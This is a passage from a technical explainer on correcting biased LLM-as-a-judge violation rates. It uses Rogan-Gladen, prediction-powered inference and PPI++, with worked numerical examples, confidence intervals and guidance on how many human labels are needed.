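flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

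Suppose a judge flags 9% of the replies from each of two generators, A and B. On A's replies, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so A's true rate is 0.04 / 0.75, or 5.3%. On B's replies, its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.98, perhaps because B's flattery is subtler. B's true rate is therefore 0.07 / 0.58, or 12.1%.

| Per 1,000 replies | Generator A | Generator B |
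|---|---|---|
| True violations | 53 | 121 |
| Violations the judge flags | 43 | 72 |
| Clean replies the judge flags | 47 | 18 |
| All flags | 90 | 90 |

B breaks the principle more than twice as often as A, but their raw scores are equal.

A raw rate is correct only if the judge's misses and false alarms cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that they cancel at only one true rate, (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). This is 20% for the judge's error rates on A and 4.8% for those on B. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below this value and too low when it is above.

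Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on 95% of labels can still misstate the violation rate by up to 5 percentage points in either direction. Without more information about the judge's errors, its raw rates are certain to rank two generators correctly only if their true rates differ by more than 10 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

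In the second method, people label a random sample of the generator's replies. The evaluator then subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's flagged rate on the full set, without using sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general approach, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023.

Suppose the judge has labelled 10,000 of A's replies, and people label a random 300 of them and find 16 violations. The judge flags 27 of the 300, of which 13 are violations and 14 are clean. Its average error is (27 − 16) / 300, or 3.7 percentage points, so subtracting this from the judge's 9% gives a corrected rate of 5.3%. In a sample of 300 from B, people find 36 violations and the judge again flags 27. The average error is −3 points, so the corrected rate is 9 − (−3) = 12%.

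An estimated rate can be close to the true rate even when many labels are wrong, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, reports 8 false positives and 16 false negatives for its judge. These 24 wrong labels shift the rate by only 4 points.

The two corrections give nearly the same results here because the judge flags 9% of both the labelled sample and the full set. If it had raised 20 false alarms in A's sample instead of 14, which could easily happen by chance, it would have flagged 33 of the 300, or 11%. PPI would then give 3.3% and Rogan-Gladen 2.6%, while the human labels alone would still give 5.3%.

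One formula covers all three estimates:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the full set − flagged rate in the sample)

If λ is 0, the evaluator ignores the judge. PPI sets λ to 1, and a refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that λ for Rogan-Gladen is 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

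In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the best weight to give the judge. When the full set is large, it is the share of flagged texts that are violations minus the share of passed texts that are violations. For A, this is 47% − 1%, or about 0.46. This difference can't exceed 1, which is the weight PPI uses, and the Rogan-Gladen weight can't fall below 1 for a judge that is better than chance. PPI therefore gives an imperfect judge too much weight, and Rogan-Gladen gives it even more. This is why PPI has the smaller variance of the two unless the judge is perfect, which Chen and colleagues prove for large random samples.

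### Confidence intervals

With 10,000 judge labels, the 95% interval for A's flagged rate runs from 8.4% to 9.6%, which excludes the true rate. A valid interval must also account for what the evaluator doesn't know about the judge. For the Rogan-Gladen estimate, the variance is approximately:

[F(1 − F)/N + (1 − V)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/c + V² × Se(1 − Se)/v] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

F is the flagged rate among N replies, and V is the corrected violation rate. Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the human sample contains c clean replies and v violations. The three terms account for uncertainty in the flagged rate, specificity and sensitivity, in that order.

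For A, with 284 clean replies and 16 violations, the three terms are 0.000008, 0.000150 and 0.000028. The standard error is 1.8 points, and the interval runs from 1.8% to 8.9%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 300 human labels, so having the judge label a million replies instead of 10,000 would only reduce the margin of error from 3.6 to 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues adjust this interval for small samples by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts. In their simulations with 200 human labels, the adjusted 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel out.

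A bootstrap can account for the same uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether reviewers' comments on scientific papers are similar. Each of the bootstrap's 10,000 repetitions resampled the 82 papers and drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, based on 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs.

With PPI, the human sample determines how precisely the evaluator knows the judge's average error. The methods can be compared using Chen and colleagues' variance formulas, with 300 random human labels, 10,000 judge labels, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95:

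| Method | 95% margin if the true rate is 5.3% | 95% margin if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.5 points | ±5.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.6 | ±5.0 |
| PPI | ±2.8 | ±4.0 |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 | ±3.8 |

All three corrections improve on the human labels alone when violations are common, but Rogan-Gladen and plain PPI are less precise than those labels when violations are rare. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Rogan-Gladen with human labels alone. According to their formula for large samples, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and a judge never helps if both measures are below about 85%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

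Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, using two judges and three pairs of models. They treated a random tenth of the human choices as known. The 90% intervals had average widths of 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. PPI++ did best, but the 41 to 49 human choices in each sample would have given an interval of roughly 24 to 26 points on their own, so the judges, which were not much better than chance, seem to have added nothing.

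PPI is unbiased at any sample size if the labelled sample is random. Rogan-Gladen has some bias in small samples because it divides by an estimate. Chen and colleagues found considerable bias when only 20 of 2,000 texts had human labels.

### Choosing which texts people label

Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the human labels unequally between clean texts and violations:

clean / violating ≈ (1/F − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

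For A, the ratio is about 5 to 1, or 250 clean replies and 50 violations. Their formula is an approximation for accurate judges, and minimising the variance directly gives about 272 and 28. Both splits give a margin within 0.1 points of the 3.6 from a random sample. An equal split would increase it to 4.5 points, because A has so many clean replies that a small error in specificity matters more than a larger error in sensitivity. So enriched sampling may do little to make a Rogan-Gladen estimate more precise, though it is a good way to learn which violations a judge misses.

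Nobody knows which replies are violations before people label them, so an evaluator can't directly choose how many violations and non-violations to include in the labeled sample. They can sample flagged and unflagged replies at different rates, but then have to weight the results to correct for those rates.

### Judges that are barely better than chance

The denominator in the Rogan-Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags violations and clean texts at the same rate. When it is 0, the flagged rate does not depend on the true rate, and the formula divides by zero.

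When J is just above 0, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the corrected rate. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.15 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 9% of replies. J is 0.10 and the corrected rate is 40%. If the specificity were 0.94 or 0.96, the corrected rate would be 33% or 45%. For generator A's judge, which has a J of 0.75, the same changes in specificity would move the corrected rate only to 4.1% or 6.6%.

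Estimates can also fall below zero. In the recommender audit, the specificity for MovieLens, a film catalogue, was estimated from three human labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a judge that flagged nothing although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a flagged rate of 0, the Rogan-Gladen estimate cannot be positive. PPI would return the human rate, but only if people had labelled a random sample, because the judge's average error would then be minus that rate.

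Even with a decent judge, a correction based on very few labels can make the estimate worse. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner showing that the Rogan-Gladen estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw rate. For generator A, this happens with fewer than about 70 random human labels. Using the raw rate instead would still leave an error of 3.7 points, so the remedy is more human labels.

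PPI++ handles weak judges better than Rogan-Gladen does. As J approaches 0, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the violation rate in the human-labeled sample. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of a judge with 60% sensitivity and specificity, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

### Reusing error rates

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator remains unbiased when the labelled sample has a different violation rate from the full set, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

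Suppose people label a random sample of A's replies to provocative messages, and 20% are violations. With the same error rates as before, the judge flags 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 20% of this sample, so its average error is zero. An evaluator who used this sample to correct the judge's 9% flag rate on ordinary traffic with PPI would leave it at 9%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 5.3%. PPI++ has the same problem.

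Chen and colleagues' ranking of the methods therefore holds when the labelled sample is random, but a narrow interval around a biased estimate is worse than a wide one around the true value. Lee and colleagues' argument depends on a stronger assumption, that the judge's sensitivity stays the same when the violation rate changes. This assumption could fail because provocative messages may produce more blatant flattery, which is easier to detect.

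The same assumption would let an evaluator measure the judge's errors on one generator and apply them to another. Applying A's error rates to B gives 5.3% instead of 12.1%, because the formula then has the same inputs for both generators. When an evaluator applies the same error rates to two generators, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, so the correction can't fix a wrong ranking but can make it look more convincing.

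Fiedler simulated this problem with two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. The judge's J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. When J differed most, the shared Rogan-Gladen correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model stayed comparatively stable.

Fiedler then tested two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimated accuracy gaps in favour of Gemma, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

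| Method | Maths (true gap +0.3) | Biology (true gap +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using Qwen's error rates for both models made an already wrong result much larger. PPI++ gave the right direction but overestimated the gap, and its interval excluded the true value. All the biology results use one random split of the questions, so an unlucky split could explain the overestimate.

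Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and the difference in J between models. Reports should also name the correction used, say whether the models share human labels, and state which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. If J is low or differs greatly between models, evaluators should make weaker claims instead of choosing the method that gives the most appealing result.

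The difference in J between two generators is a useful warning, but a small difference is not enough to justify using the same error rates for both. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on one generator, and 0.95 and 0.80 on another. J is 0.75 for both, yet applying the first generator's error rates to the second would overestimate its violation rate by 20 points. Fiedler's engineering questions showed a similar problem, although the interval for the difference in J included zero. Mistral Large rejected 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, and the shared correction estimated a gap of 20.8 points when the true gap was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

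### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many texts the judge labels, a correction can't make each human label worth more than 1 / (1 − φ²) human labels used alone, where φ is the phi coefficient between the judge's labels and the reference labels. For generator A, φ² is 0.35 and the limit is 1.53, so the 300 human labels combined with unlimited judge labels are worth at most 459 human labels used alone. For B, the limit is 1.77.

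Their main result is that the limit is at most 2 when the judge agrees with the reference labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, provided both rates are at least 50%. Dorner and colleagues had in mind frontier models, which may be better than any available judge. In a checklist evaluation, however, the model's success rate is the share of its replies that are clean, which is also the accuracy of a judge that never flags anything. The limit of 2 therefore applies to any judge that is no more accurate than one that never flags anything. This includes the judge of generator A, which is 94.2% accurate, compared with 94.7% for never flagging.

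The limit follows from the best λ for PPI++. With a large full set, φ² equals this λ times J. If a judge is no more accurate than one that flags nothing, it raises at least as many false alarms as correct flags. At most half of its flags are then correct, so λ can't exceed 0.5. J can't exceed 1, so φ² is at most 0.5 and the limit is at most 2.

A more accurate judge can further reduce the number of human labels needed. If a judge makes ε errors for every violation, with ε no greater than 1, PPI++ can reduce that number by a factor of at most 2/ε. A tenfold reduction therefore requires at most one error for every five violations. At 2% prevalence, that means the judge must be at least 99.6% accurate.

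The proofs make several assumptions:

- People label a random sample, chosen without regard to the judge's answers.
- The correction is unbiased and uses only the labels, not the content of individual texts.
- For the limit of 2, the judge meets the accuracy condition.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot replies, Dorner and colleagues found that the limit on label savings was below a factor of 2, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also extended the limit of 2 to PPI++ with a judge that gives probabilities, under a similar accuracy condition. Dividing texts into groups before sampling could save more labels, but in their tests with frontier models it rarely cut the number needed by more than a factor of 2. The best opportunity for larger savings is a task that is much easier to judge than to perform. Spotting an invented childhood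 may fit that description better than spotting flattery.

### What a correction assumes, and when to recalibrate

Every correction estimates the rate that the human labellers would have found, so if they misread the criterion, the corrected rate reflects their misreading. In DICES, for example, correcting a judge towards the crowd's majority would still leave the violation rate 26 points below the experts' figure. Annotators who can see the judge's answer may also copy some of its errors, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is and the correction too small. The form in the recommender audit displayed the judge's answer, and the study acknowledges that this could have influenced the annotators.

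The labelled sample must also represent the full set. PPI needs a random sample of the same generator's replies to the same mix of messages. Rogan-Gladen allows the violation rate to differ between the sample and the full set, but violations must be as easy to detect in one as in the other, and so must clean texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured its judge's error rates on pairs that included AI reviews, then applied them to pairs of human reviews. It describes the assumption that the rates carry over as plausible but untested.

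If error rates differ between kinds of text, such as short and long replies, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the violation rate and the judge's errors together, and also allows error rates to differ between groups. Both approaches need enough human labels in each group.

Checking whether a judge's error rates carry over to a new generator can take as much labeling as starting again. For an even chance of detecting the difference between specificities of 0.95 and 0.98, people need to label about 290 clean replies from each generator. Detecting the difference between sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.60 takes about 38 violations from each, which means labeling about 720 random replies from A and 320 from B. Those 720 labels would give A's violation rate to within 1.6 points without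 a judge. Reusing error rates saves labels mainly when an evaluator checks the judge carefully once and then runs many evaluations of similar texts. Replies from the judge's own model family need a separate check, because judges can miss more failures in their own output.

The work needed after a change depends on the method:

| Change | Rogan-Gladen | PPI and PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model or new judge prompt | Run the new judge on the stored human-labelled replies | The same |
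| New generator or new release | Label enough of its replies to check both error rates | Label a new random sample of its replies |
| New mix of user messages | Check the error rates if the replies differ in kind | Label a new random sample |
| Revised criterion or annotation guide | Have people relabel the sample, then rerun the judge | The same |

These checks are necessary even when the flagged rate is stable. If a developer replaced generator A with generator B, the judge would flag 9% both before and after.
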